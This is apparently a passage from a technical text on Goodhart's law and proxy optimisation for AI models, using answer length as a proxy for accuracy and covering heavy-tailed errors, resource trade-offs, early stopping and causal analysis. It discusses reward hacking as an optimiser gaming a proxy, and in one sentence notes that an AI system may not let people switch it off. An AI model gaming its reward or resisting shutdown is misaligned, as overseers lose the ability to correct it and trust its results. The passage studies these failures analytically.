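This error has infinite variance, so length and accuracy have no correlation coefficient. The result also holds when the variance is finite. If P(ξ > t) = 1/t³, the correlation is 0.76, higher than the 0.71 that the other two errors produce, and mean accuracy is 0.78, 0.27 and 0.03 at the three thresholds. The proxy with the highest coefficient does worst at thresholds of 11 and above.

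### When selection achieves nothing

Thomas and Kwa prove that this return to the average is general. They assume that accuracy x and error ξ are independent, and add three conditions:

- x has a finite mean.
- ξ is *subexponential*: if ξ₁ and ξ₂ are independent draws of the error, P(ξ₁ + ξ₂ > t) / P(ξ > t) tends to 2 as t grows.
- The tail of x is lighter than that of ξ by more than a linear factor: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(x > t) / P(ξ > t) tends to 0.

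Then E[x | x + ξ ≥ t] tends to E[x] as t grows, so in the limit, selecting by the proxy does no better than picking an answer at random. This is called *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The ratio in the second condition tends to 2 because the sum of two such errors is large almost only when one of them is large by itself, and either error can be the large one. Power laws, log-normal distributions, and tails that fall like exp(−tᵃ) with a between 0 and 1 all meet this condition, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.

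The proof tracks how selection reweights each level of accuracy. Let

q(v) = P(ξ > t − v) / P(ξ > t),

which compares the chance of passing for an answer with accuracy v to the chance for an answer with accuracy 0. Selection multiplies the probability of accuracy v by q(v), up to a constant. If q(v) were 1 everywhere, the distribution of accuracy would be the same after selection as before. The proof chooses a cutoff h(t) that grows with t, but slowly, and splits the possible accuracies into four ranges.

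- **Below −h(t).** Such answers are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer because q(v) is below 1. Since x has a finite mean, they contribute almost nothing to the average.
- **Between −h(t) and h(t).** Almost all ordinary answers are here. The tail of ξ is so flat near t that q(v) is close to 1 throughout, so selection barely alters their relative frequencies.
- **Between h(t) and t − h(t).** To pass, these answers need both a fairly large accuracy and a fairly large error. Subexponential errors make this combination much less likely than one extreme error.
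- **Above t − h(t).** Here accuracy is high enough to reach the threshold with little or no help from error. These answers could raise the average a great deal, since each has an accuracy near t or higher. The third condition makes them rare enough that they don't.

Only the second range matters in the limit, and there accuracy keeps its original distribution.

Thomas and Kwa also prove that mean accuracy among the selected answers grows without limit if P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors, and x is independent of ξ, has a finite mean and has no upper limit. For any level c, answers with accuracy below c need at least one more unit of error to pass than answers with accuracy above c + 1. As the threshold rises, errors that large become vanishingly rare relative to errors one unit smaller, so the share of selected answers with accuracy below c tends to 0. Exponential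 errors fall between the two theorems because the ratio is constant, and selection then produces a fixed improvement if accuracy is bounded.

Both theorems describe a limit that actual selection doesn't reach. A length cap of 500 words rules out arbitrarily large errors, and no designer draws infinitely many answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) restates both results alongside a theorem about KL penalties in training. It acknowledges that a quantity with finitely many values cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, but treats it as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over that range. The practical question is whether accuracy peaks and starts to fall before the designer runs out of answers.

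### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify outcomes by the correlation between goal and measure among the top fraction α of cases, as α shrinks. They call it a *weak* Goodhart's law if the correlation goes to zero and a *strong* one if it becomes negative.

In one of their examples, accuracy is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Exponential variables are memoryless, so the expected excess error is the same however much error an answer needed to pass. Once the threshold is so high that every answer needs some error to pass, length is therefore independent of accuracy among those that pass, and the coefficient is exactly zero. Their mean accuracy stays constant at above the overall average, and is close to the maximum if the error is small.

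With power-law errors, by contrast, the expected excess over the threshold grows with the amount of error needed to reach it. An inaccurate answer needs more error to pass the threshold, so when it passes, it tends to pass by more. The longest selected answers are therefore the least accurate on average, which makes the coefficient negative.

This can happen even if the original correlation is almost perfect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that as the error shrinks and the overall correlation approaches 1, the correlation among the top cases can approach −0.5. This occurs when the error's tail is close to 1/t³ and the designer keeps a share of roughly √3 ε, where ε is the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. Mean accuracy at that point is still close to its maximum, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that selection has failed so far, but it is a reason to be cautious about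 selecting further.

For errors of this kind, they suggest keeping at least a share ε of the cases, as a rough guide. The designer can then narrow the cases to about the top half at a correlation of 0.9, and to the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. At 0.6, ε is 4/3, so the rule permits no selection at all. Their guide for normal errors is far more lenient, and at 0.99 it would allow the designer to keep as few as about one case in 50 billion.

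Heavy tails in the goal can delay or prevent the problem. If both goal and error follow power laws and the goal's tail is heavier, the coefficient among the top cases tends to 1, because their high proxy values come from the goal. If the error's tail is heavier, the coefficient eventually turns negative, but selection may have to be very strict before it does. In one numerical example, this happens only when the designer keeps about one case in four million.

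El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyse log-normal errors mathematically. Their simulations suggested that the goal might rise, fall and then rise again as selection became stricter, although they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Thomas and Kwa's theorem applies here, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal is bounded. It implies that the goal must return to its average in the limit, so any second rise would be temporary.

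When the error is independent of accuracy, optimisation can't leave the designer worse off on average than before, although the word "strong" suggests it does. For any given error, an answer passes only if its accuracy exceeds some level, and discarding the answers below that level can't lower the average accuracy. Since this holds for every value of the error, E[x | y > t] is never below E[x]. Further selection can still lose the gains that earlier selection made.

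*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* avoids this ambiguity by redefining the terms according to the mean of the goal. There, "strong" means that the goal falls to its minimum, and "weak" means that it stays below some level short of its maximum. A third term, "benign", covers cases in which the coefficient vanishes but the goal still reaches its maximum. The same case can therefore have different labels in the two papers:

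| Accuracy and independent error | Correlation among selected | Mean accuracy among selected | 2024 label | 2025 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal | Falls slowly to 0 | Rises without limit | Weak | Benign |
| Uniform, exponential | 0 beyond a threshold | Levels off above average | Weak | Weak |
| Uniform, power law | Negative, then approaches 0 | Rises, then returns to average | Strong | Weak |

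### When the error depends on accuracy

In a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, welcomed the use of mathematics but called its assumption of independent error implausible. People usually worry about a proxy because it behaves differently in different domains. Smiling faces ordinarily indicate happy people, but not in a world that contains many more lifelike models of people than actual people. Similarly, an expert can judge most research proposals well, but not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Kosoy saw no reason to expect such failures to behave like random noise.

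Her objection applies to length. Suppose that accuracy is 1 or −1 as before and that the error ξ is standard normal, except in the 1% of inaccurate answers that contain runaway repetition. For those, let P(ξ > t) = 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. The overall correlation is 0.70, barely below the 0.71 without repetition. Among answers with a proxy value above 3, about 1% of the total, mean accuracy is 0.98. Above 5 it is −0.19. Above 7 it is almost exactly −1, because practically all of these answers, one in 100,000 overall, are inaccurate and contain runaway repetition.

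Thomas and Kwa had already listed independence as one of their two "really strong assumptions", along with treating optimisation as conditioning. They expect more elaborate plans to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate, though they note exceptions such as formal proofs, which are easy to check. In replies to other readers with similar doubts, they defended independence as a starting point. They argued that some features that impress evaluators for no good reason, such as an optimistic tone, may vary more or less separately from the features that make a plan good. Earlier work had also shown that optimising one goal can damage another, and they wanted to show that optimisation can fail even without such a conflict.

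This is a reasonable defence of the negative theorem, which only has to show that failure is possible, but a weaker defence of the positive one. A designer who relies on light-tailed errors for safety needs independence to hold at least approximately, and Kwa and colleagues concede that it seems not to hold in practice.

They also show that a weaker assumption, that the error averages zero and has a light tail at every level of accuracy, isn't enough. Let accuracy x be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a standard deviation of 2 when x lies between −1 and 1, and exactly zero otherwise. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, mean accuracy would rise without limit as selection became stronger. Making the proxy more precise for very good and very bad answers prevents this, because a proxy value of 10 is then far more likely to come from an ordinary answer with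 a large error than from an answer with an accuracy of 10. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of mean accuracy as 0. It should be 1, because among answers between −1 and 1, those near 1 need the least error to reach a high proxy value, but their conclusion still holds because the limit is finite.

Dependence between the error and the goal can also push the goal below its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every value of the goal, but a thicker tail at worse values. As selection becomes stricter, the mean of the goal falls to minus infinity, because selection favours the outcomes with the thickest error tails, which here are the worst ones. Checking that the proxy was unbiased and equally precise for good and bad answers would not have revealed the problem.

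They argue that feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce such dependence, and illustrate this with a simulation. A recommender adjusts its suggestions up or down according to a user's responses, while the user's preferences drift towards what the recommender has already shown. The measure of user satisfaction underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 randomly chosen step sizes for the adjustment, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The step size with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539. The model is deliberately simple and its designers chose the parameters, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is.

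*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops independence in two specific settings. In one, goal and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. When the measure exceeds a high threshold m, the mean of the goal is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The goal therefore rises without limit if a + c is positive. The paper ensures this by assuming that the goal varies more than the error, but a positive correlation between goal and measure is enough, since a + c is their covariance. If goal and error are jointly normal, so are goal and measure, and the calculation for the top 1% at the start of this section applies with a different coefficient. Joint normality can't represent Kosoy's objection, because under it the relationship between length and accuracy doesn't change at extreme lengths.

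The paper concludes that a negative covariance between goal and error raises the expected goal. This is true when selecting cases above a fixed threshold m, but it can be false when selecting a fixed share of cases. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, changing c from 0 to −0.3 raises the multiplier of m from 0.67 to 0.78. But the measure varies less, so fewer cases exceed m. Among the 1% of cases with the highest measure, the mean goal falls from 2.18 to 1.97.

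In the other setting, the goal G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and minimum 0, and low values of G make large values of the error ξ more likely. For s ≥ η, where η is the smallest possible error, P(ξ > s | G) = exp(−G·((s/η)ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)). Across all cases, the error has a power-law tail that is lighter for larger b. Among cases whose proxy value exceeds a high threshold m, the mean of G is approximately (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, which tends to the minimum of 0 as m grows.

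This expression shrinks faster when b is larger, so the paper concludes that a lighter-tailed error makes the goal fall faster. This result again depends on comparing equal thresholds. The share of cases above m is also approximately (η/m)ᵇ⁻¹, so under strict enough selection the goal's mean among the top α of cases is about α, whatever the value of b.

In this setting, a proxy can look excellent, with a correlation between goal and measure above 0.99 when b = 4 and η = 0.1. With these values, the mean of the goal rises from 1 to about 12 as the designer narrows the selection to one case in 200,000. It then falls as the selection narrows further, dropping below 1 at about one case in 6 million.

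## When the two features compete for resources

Selection can only pick from the answers a model already gives, but an optimiser that controls how the model allocates its computation can produce new ones. If writing and fact-checking share a limited amount of computation, the optimiser can make answers longer by shifting computation from fact-checking to writing, at the expense of accuracy.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of trade-off. A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature, and each feature has a lower bound. A cost function, continuous and strictly increasing in every feature, determines which states are feasible with the available resources. True utility also increases in every feature, but the proxy depends on only some of them. The rest are *unmentioned features*. The optimiser starts at a feasible state and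 moves by any route through feasible states until the proxy approaches its highest attainable value.

Their example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the features can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimises this proxy, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls.

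If the proxy is the sum of its two features and no feature can go below zero, the optimiser raises revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of 14.1. An even split would give each feature 5, for a total of 20. The optimiser would reach 14.1 whichever two features the designers chose, so a system that starts with a higher total always ends up worse off.

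### The exchange argument

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimiser converges to a state that maximises the proxy, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. We can follow the proof with a feasible set that Neth uses, taking x as accuracy and y as length, in arbitrary units:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

Suppose the proxy is y and some state with x above zero maximises it. Take x = 2 and y = 4, which uses the whole budget, since 4 + 16 = 20.

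1. Lower accuracy slightly, from 2 to 1.9. Cost is strictly increasing in x, so it falls, here to 19.73.
2. The proxy doesn't depend on accuracy, so its value is still 4.
3. Cost is continuous, so the saving pays for at least a small increase in length. Raising y to 4.024 brings the cost back to 20.
4. The proxy is now higher than before, so the original state did not maximise it.

The same exchange is possible whenever x is above zero, so the proxy's optimum must be at x = 0. The optimiser trades accuracy for length even when the gain in length is very small, because the proxy doesn't reward accuracy. For example, lowering accuracy from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08 units of length.

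### True utility x, proxy utility y

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true utility increases in every feature, so length would have some value of its own. Neth points out in his appendix that the proof never uses this assumption. The proof requires proxy utility to increase in the features the proxy includes, but has no requirement for true utility. It therefore also covers a correlated proxy, where true utility is x and proxy utility is y.

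With the feasible set above, the proxy's maximum is at x = 0 and y = log₂ 19, or about 4.25. Suppose the model starts at x = 3 and y = 3, which uses 16 units of the budget. The rest of the budget can raise length to 3.58 without reducing accuracy. Gaining the remaining 0.66 units of length requires giving up all three units of accuracy.

Neth defines two measures of the damage. *Actual proxy loss* is true utility at the start minus true utility at the proxy's maximum, which is 3 here. *Ideal proxy loss* replaces the starting value with the highest attainable true utility. A designer who put all the resources into accuracy would reach x = 4.25, so the ideal loss is 4.25. This is also the most that it would be worth paying, in units of true utility, to find and maximise the true objective instead of the proxy. (Neth assumes that only one state maximises the proxy. If there are several, he suggests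 using the one with the lowest true utility.)

A subset proxy does less damage in the same situation. If length also had value, so that true utility was x + y, the optimiser would stop at the same state, but that state would be worth 4.25 instead of 0. The best attainable total is 6.64, so the ideal loss would be 2.40. The actual loss from (3, 3) would be 1.75, and a model that started at (2, 2) would gain 0.25. With the correlated proxy, a model can't gain from any starting point, because the optimiser ends at the lowest feasible accuracy.

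*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) calls a proxy *catastrophic* if expected true utility falls to its minimum as optimisation becomes more powerful, for any initial distribution over states and any optimisation method. Length is a catastrophic proxy if true utility depends only on accuracy, but not if it depends equally on accuracy and length.

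They also show that a catastrophe does not require competition for resources. One of their models has finitely many states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. There is a catastrophic proxy that gives the correct value to every state but one, unless all states have the same true value or some state is perfect. In their example, a railway controller values three settings of the switches correctly but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. The result proves only that such a proxy exists. The exchange argument is stronger within its own assumptions, because it applies to every proxy that increases in its features and leaves accuracy out.

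The harm at x = 0 depends on what the lower bound represents. A model that does no checking may still get most facts right from memory. The lower bound would then correspond to a fairly accurate answer, and the loss would be small.

### Why the correlation was positive before

If more length means less accuracy, it may seem odd that anyone observed a positive correlation. This can happen when budgets vary. Suppose the model gives these four answers equally often, and the budget is the limit on 2ˣ + 2ʸ:

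| Budget | Share spent on writing | Length y | Accuracy x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One third | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Two thirds | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | One third | 3 | 4 |
| 24 | Two thirds | 4 | 3 |

The correlation between length and accuracy is 0.6 across the four answers, but −1 within either budget. The earlier example with well-documented and obscure topics had the same pattern, but there the policy could only choose between answers the model already gave. Here an optimiser can change how each budget is split between length and accuracy. It sets accuracy to zero at both budgets and raises length to 2.32 and 4.52, so average accuracy falls from 2.5 to 0. The correlation coefficient is then undefined because accuracy no longer varies. Neth suggests that correlations disappear under optimisation because it minimises features the objective doesn't mention.

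The correlation depends on how much the budget varies compared with the split. Write y = A + D and x = A − D, where A reflects the size of the budget and D reflects how far the split favours writing. If A and D are uncorrelated,

ρ = (var A − var D) / (var A + var D).

The correlation is 0.6 when A has four times the variance of D, as in the table. With a fixed budget, A has zero variance, so the correlation is −1.

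Evolutionary biologists have a similar explanation for why trade-offs in animals often don't show up when researchers compare individuals. Animals must divide limited resources between competing uses, such as the number and the size of their offspring. In a 1986 model, van Noordwijk and de Jong separated the acquisition of resources from their allocation. They concluded that trade-offs are harder to detect when acquisition varies a lot relative to allocation, because some individuals have more resources to spend on every use.

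A positive correlation between length and accuracy among ordinary answers is therefore poor evidence that the two don't compete. A designer can look for competition by comparing answers that used the same amount of computation, but only if the model sometimes divides that computation differently. If it always uses half of it for writing, the designer can't learn from the data what another split would do.

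The outcome also depends on which quantity the optimiser controls. If it can increase the budget but not change the split, doubling the budget adds one unit each to length and accuracy. Because the two rise together, rewarding length would work well in this case.

### Where the proof can fail

The first step of the exchange argument assumes that lowering accuracy always saves resources. This is false if accuracy is an input to length. For example, a model that looks up reliable sources may find more to write about, which makes each additional paragraph cheaper. Replace the feasible set with

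2ˣ + 2ʸ⁻ˣ ≤ 20,

again with x and y at least zero. Accuracy still has a cost of its own, in the first term, but it lowers the cost of length in the second. The longest affordable answer now has x = 3.32 and y = 6.64. Lowering x to 3 at that length would raise the cost to 20.5, which is over the budget, so the exchange is impossible. The optimiser maximises length and produces fairly high accuracy as a by-product. Accuracy is still below the 4.32 that a designer could reach by ignoring length.

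Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion using a model based on the economists Holmström and Milgrom's work on employees with several tasks. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort between dimensions of quality, and an evaluation covers only some of them. They argue that if dimensions are linked in production, effort on an evaluated one can also improve an unevaluated one, which reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it unless the link is perfect. They make this argument in a remark, and their proof assumes that effort on one dimension never affects another.

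Their model also gives a second reason why accuracy might not fall to its minimum. The agent may care partly about the true objective. Let λ be the weight that its behaviour puts on the evaluation, and 1 − λ the weight on what the designer wants. Wang and Huang assume that every dimension has some true value, but we can set the value of length to zero. If the evaluation rewards only length, length then has weight λ and accuracy has weight 1 − λ. Suppose that each feature equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and that equal weights mean equal returns. The best allocation divides effort in proportion to the squares of the weights:

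| λ | Share of effort on accuracy | Accuracy, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 6% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy reaches its minimum only at λ = 1, which corresponds to the pure proxy optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Even a small weight on accuracy preserves some of it, because under this assumption the first units of effort on a neglected feature bring large returns.

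A cap on the reward for length also blocks the exchange of accuracy for length. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's features have lower bounds but no separate upper bounds. If the designer doesn't reward length beyond y = 3, cutting accuracy to add length past that point no longer raises the proxy value. Any accuracy from 0 to 3.58 is then compatible with the maximum proxy value and the original budget of 20. The cap therefore allows a good outcome without making one likely, and the theorem no longer predicts what happens to accuracy.

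Finally, the theorem describes where optimisation ends, not how quickly it gets there. From (3, 3), one optimiser might use up the spare budget first and reduce accuracy later, while another might abandon fact-checking at once. Both satisfy the model's assumptions and end at x = 0, but a designer who stopped them early would get very different results from the two. Neth acknowledges that the theorem implies nothing about the short run without further assumptions about the path.

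### Does minimising a feature make things worse?

When several features are valuable, driving some of them to their lower bounds isn't necessarily bad. Suppose the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Spending everything on y drives x to its lower bound, but it maximises both the proxy and true utility. An additional condition has to rule out cases like this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that, for every u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have true utility of at least u is closed and bounded, even when the lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either exceed the available resources or push true utility below u. The x + 2y example fails because one can keep trading x for y one to one, and true utility keeps rising.

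The paper's second theorem states that, for proxies that omit at least one feature, Compactness holds exactly when optimising any such proxy pushes true utility down to any chosen level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted feature is low enough. For example, suppose the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the proxy is y. Optimising the proxy gives a true utility of 4.25 if the lower bound of x is 0, and −5.68 if it is −10.

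Neth's first objection is that the theorem applies only when lower bounds are low, and they may not be. The model that started at (2, 2) gained 0.25 from proxy optimisation even though Compactness holds there. His second objection is that Compactness excludes every utility function that cannot fall below some level. With such a function, every feasible state is at or above that level, and the feasible states extend downwards without limit. For example, the function 1/(1 + e⁻⁽ˣ⁺ʸ⁾) ranks states exactly as x + y does but always lies between 0 and 1. It violates Compactness, although the optimiser moves to the same corner and the designer would regret it just as much.

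A correlated proxy is another counterexample. If true utility is x, one can lower y without limit and without reducing true utility or exceeding the budget, so the set is unbounded and Compactness fails. Yet maximising y reduces accuracy to its minimum.

Neth replaces Compactness with two conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Maximising the proxy puts every unmentioned feature at its lower bound, so the resulting state can't be one of the best, and the ideal proxy loss is positive. *Actual Balance* holds if some unmentioned feature starts above its lower bound and every feasible state that minimises this feature has lower true utility than the starting state. The actual proxy loss is then positive.

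For subset proxies, these conditions are substantive claims about value. Neth defends them by arguing that the world is already somewhat "well-rounded". For example, a university department whose papers have some significance would be worse off if its papers had none, however many it published. Not everyone will accept this for every feature, and Actual Balance fails for the model that starts at (2, 2) with true utility x + y.

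The conditions hold almost automatically for a correlated proxy. Only accuracy matters, so a state with minimal accuracy can't be best unless accuracy can't vary. Actual Balance holds whenever the model starts with more than minimal accuracy. The remaining question is whether the exchange argument applies, which depends on whether accuracy and length compete.

### Changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the proxy as optimisation proceeds. Their method uses the *sensitivity* of each feature, meaning the increase in true utility per unit of resources when the feature rises slightly. If true utility is x + y, then at x = 2 and y = 4 the sensitivities are 0.36 for accuracy and 0.09 for length, so a small amount of extra resources raises true utility four times as much when it goes to accuracy as when it goes to length.

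They prove that a proxy containing the most sensitive features is safe to optimise for a while if the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning it reduces an unmentioned feature only when this helps to increase a mentioned one. Without this assumption, an optimiser could destroy a great deal of accuracy for a tiny gain in length, and the only way to guarantee against a loss would be to switch it off immediately. People must also replace the proxy before the optimiser moves too far, so the optimiser must change the world slowly enough for them to respond.

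Under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions, one version of the method provably converges to the best feasible state. In this version, the proxy at each step contains only the most and the least sensitive features, and the optimiser holds all others constant.

Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every feature and its sensitivity, when people use proxies because they can't. The objection is even stronger for correlated proxies. True utility doesn't depend on length, so length has a sensitivity of zero in every state, while accuracy always has a positive sensitivity. A designer following the method would therefore reward accuracy from the first step, but a designer who could do that wouldn't have needed length as a proxy.

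Holding unmentioned features constant is also a remedy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect to research on limiting an AI system's side effects. It makes every gain in a subset proxy a gain in true utility, provided the proxy values its features correctly. With a correlated proxy, optimisation from (3, 3) raises length to 3.58 and leaves accuracy at 3, so true utility neither rises nor falls.

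### Stopping when true utility falls

Neth's preferred remedy is less demanding, because it doesn't require measuring every feature or knowing any sensitivities. The designer optimises the proxy, watches whether true utility is rising or falling, and stops when it falls. This method isn't guaranteed to reach the best state. Neth compares it to the early stopping that Karwowski and colleagues propose for reinforcement learning.

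Suppose a model starts at (1, 1) with most of its budget unused. It might first use more of it for both writing and checking until it reaches (3, 3), then start to sacrifice accuracy. Stopping at (3, 3) keeps a two-unit gain in accuracy. If accuracy falls from the start, stopping early only limits the loss.

For answers to factual questions, the designer would have an expert check a sample regularly. Detecting a small decline takes many checks. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 and drops by 0.1, the expert must check about 800 independent answers before the change and another 800 after it for the drop to equal two standard errors. This may still be much less work than checking every answer during training, which rewarding accuracy directly would require.

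Neth also notes that the harm may appear only after a delay, that institutions may have reasons to carry on, and that an AI system may not let people switch it off. True utility can also change for reasons unrelated to the optimiser. For example, accuracy may fall because users have started asking harder questions. The designer can rule out this explanation by testing the old and new versions of the model on the same questions.

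A growing budget can hide the problem. Suppose the budget rises to 32 while the model moves from (3, 3) to a length of 4.58 and uses no extra computation for checking. Accuracy stays at 3, so the designer has no reason to stop, although splitting the new budget evenly would have raised it to 4. To notice the missed gain, the designer would have to compare the model with others that use the same amount of computation, not only with its own earlier versions.

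## Whether changing the proxy changes the goal

Even when length and accuracy don't compete for resources, making answers longer may not make them more accurate. The correlation holds among answers that were long for the usual reasons, and those reasons may be absent when an optimiser lengthens an answer.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(x | y) is the distribution of accuracy among answers *observed* to have length y. P(x | do(y)) is the distribution of accuracy when someone *sets* the length to y, whatever it would otherwise have been. In a causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects. Setting y deletes every arrow into y and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged, so an answer's length is no longer evidence about what normally determines it.

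The theorems about tails, including those in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, concern P(x | y), so they don't predict what happens when an optimiser changes y itself.

### Four sources of one correlation

In the earlier four-cell table, half the answers were long. Of the long answers, 80% were accurate, compared with 20% of the short ones. At least four mechanisms could produce these percentages, and therefore the correlation of 0.6.

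*Length causes accuracy.* Suppose the model makes fewer mistakes when it works through a question at length, so that 80% of long answers are accurate but only 20% of short ones are. Making every answer long then raises average accuracy from 0 to 0.6.

Accuracy may cause length, because correct statements may need more qualifications. Suppose half of all answers are accurate, and 80% of accurate answers are long, compared with 20% of inaccurate ones. Setting the length directly removes accuracy's effect on length but doesn't change accuracy, so half the answers are still accurate.

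*A common cause.* Suppose the model has good source material for half the questions. With it, an answer has an 89% chance of being long and, independently, an 89% chance of being accurate. Without it, both chances are 11%. Lengthening an answer doesn't improve the sources, so average accuracy stays at 0.

The way a designer selects the sample can create the correlation. Suppose all four kinds of answer are equally common, so that length and accuracy are unrelated. Two graders rate the answers, one by checking facts and the other by length, and the designer discards three quarters of the answers on which they disagree. The remaining answers have the percentages in the table, but length and accuracy are correlated only in the designer's dataset.

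The table below gives the average accuracy under each mechanism when the designer either picks long answers from the model's full output or makes all answers long.

| Source of the correlation | Picking long answers | Making answers long |
|---|---|---|
| Length causes accuracy | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Accuracy causes length | 0.6 | 0 |
| Common cause | 0.6 | 0 |
| Selection of the sample | 0 | 0 |

Real correlations often have several sources, and the effect of an intervention can have the opposite sign to the correlation. Suppose again that length and accuracy are standardised features that vary by degrees. Each extra unit of length lowers accuracy by 0.2 because it leaves more room for mistakes, but good source material makes answers both longer and more accurate, which adds 0.8 to the observed slope. The observed slope is therefore 0.6, so an answer observed at length y = 2 has an expected accuracy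 of 1.2. Lengthening an average answer to y = 2, however, gives it an expected accuracy of −0.4.

The designer cannot tell which case applies from data on length and accuracy alone, however much they collect. They could find out by running an experiment, for example by randomly choosing which questions get a long answer and comparing the accuracy of the two groups.

### A trial of heart drugs

After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats from the lower chambers of the heart are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress these extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a well-known experiment, tested this treatment and found that it did not prevent deaths, despite the correlation.

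Echt and colleagues (1991) report the results in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, and the main comparison included only patients whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. The investigators then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from arrhythmia, but 43 patients on the drugs died from it, compared with 16 on placebo.

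The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though the proxy had improved in every patient who entered the comparison. This doesn't prove the extra beats were harmless, because the drugs could have damaged the heart in some other way while suppressing them. The notation do(y) describes an ideal operation that changes y and affects other things only through y. Few real interventions are so precise. An instruction to write at least 800 words makes answers longer, but it might also distract the model from its sources. A designer therefore needs to know the effect of the specific method used to lengthen answers, which may differ from the effect of length itself.

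### Four categories of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant use the distinction between selection and intervention to classify the ways a proxy can fail.

*Regressional* failure occurs when selecting for a high proxy value also selects for error, as already seen in the tails. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In *extremal* failure, optimisation moves into a region where the observed relationship doesn't hold. The designer may have fitted a simple formula to a narrow range of cases, and terms too small to notice in that range may dominate outside it. Or the relationship itself may change at some point. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for, so a given reading then corresponds to more damage than it did before.

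Both of these can occur under pure selection. *Causal* failure requires an intervention, and what happens to the goal depends on where in the causal structure the regulator intervenes:

- **On the metric itself.** A teacher who alters students' grades has not taught them anything. A script that pads finished answers does the same to length.
- **On an intermediary between goal and metric.** Suppose accurate answers are longer because they cite more sources. Requiring five citations in every answer would make answers longer, but the model could add citations to false statements too.
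- **On a shared cause.** Better source material raises both length and accuracy. Among the improved answers, however, the correlation may be much weaker, because a cause that no longer varies can't produce a correlation.

The third case also shows that a falling correlation does not reliably indicate failure. Let c be the quality of the sources, standardised, and let length and accuracy each equal √0.6 · c plus independent noise, so that their correlation is 0.6. Setting c = 2 for every answer raises the average of each feature to 1.55 and reduces the correlation to zero. Accuracy improves greatly, but rewarding length among the new answers would not improve it further. Manheim and Garrabrant make the same point about two tests whose scores correlate because both depend on general test-taking skill. If a teacher trains that skill in everyone, the scores may correlate less, though students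 need not be worse off.

*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. In one of Manheim and Garrabrant's models, a regulator selects by a metric equal to the regulator's goal plus another factor, X. An agent who knows this favours cases in which both X and the agent's own goal are high. Suppose X is padding and the agent is an advertiser who wants answers to mention a product. The advertiser supplies padded answers that mention it, so a designer who picks the longest answers also picks advertisements, even though mentioning a product does not itself make an answer long.

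In the other adversarial cases, the regulator rewards the agent for the metric, and the agent raises it by changing something that was unobserved or constant when the regulator studied the relationship between the metric and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a *cobra effect*, after a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

### What causal diagrams add

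These categories describe how a proxy fails. To predict failure when choosing a proxy, a designer can ask how the proxy is causally related to the goal. It can be a parent (a cause of the goal), a child (an effect of the goal), a sibling (another effect of the same cause), or causally unconnected to the goal. Directly raising the proxy can be expected to change the goal only if the proxy is a parent. This method gives a prediction that correlation alone does not, but the designer must know the causal diagram to use it.

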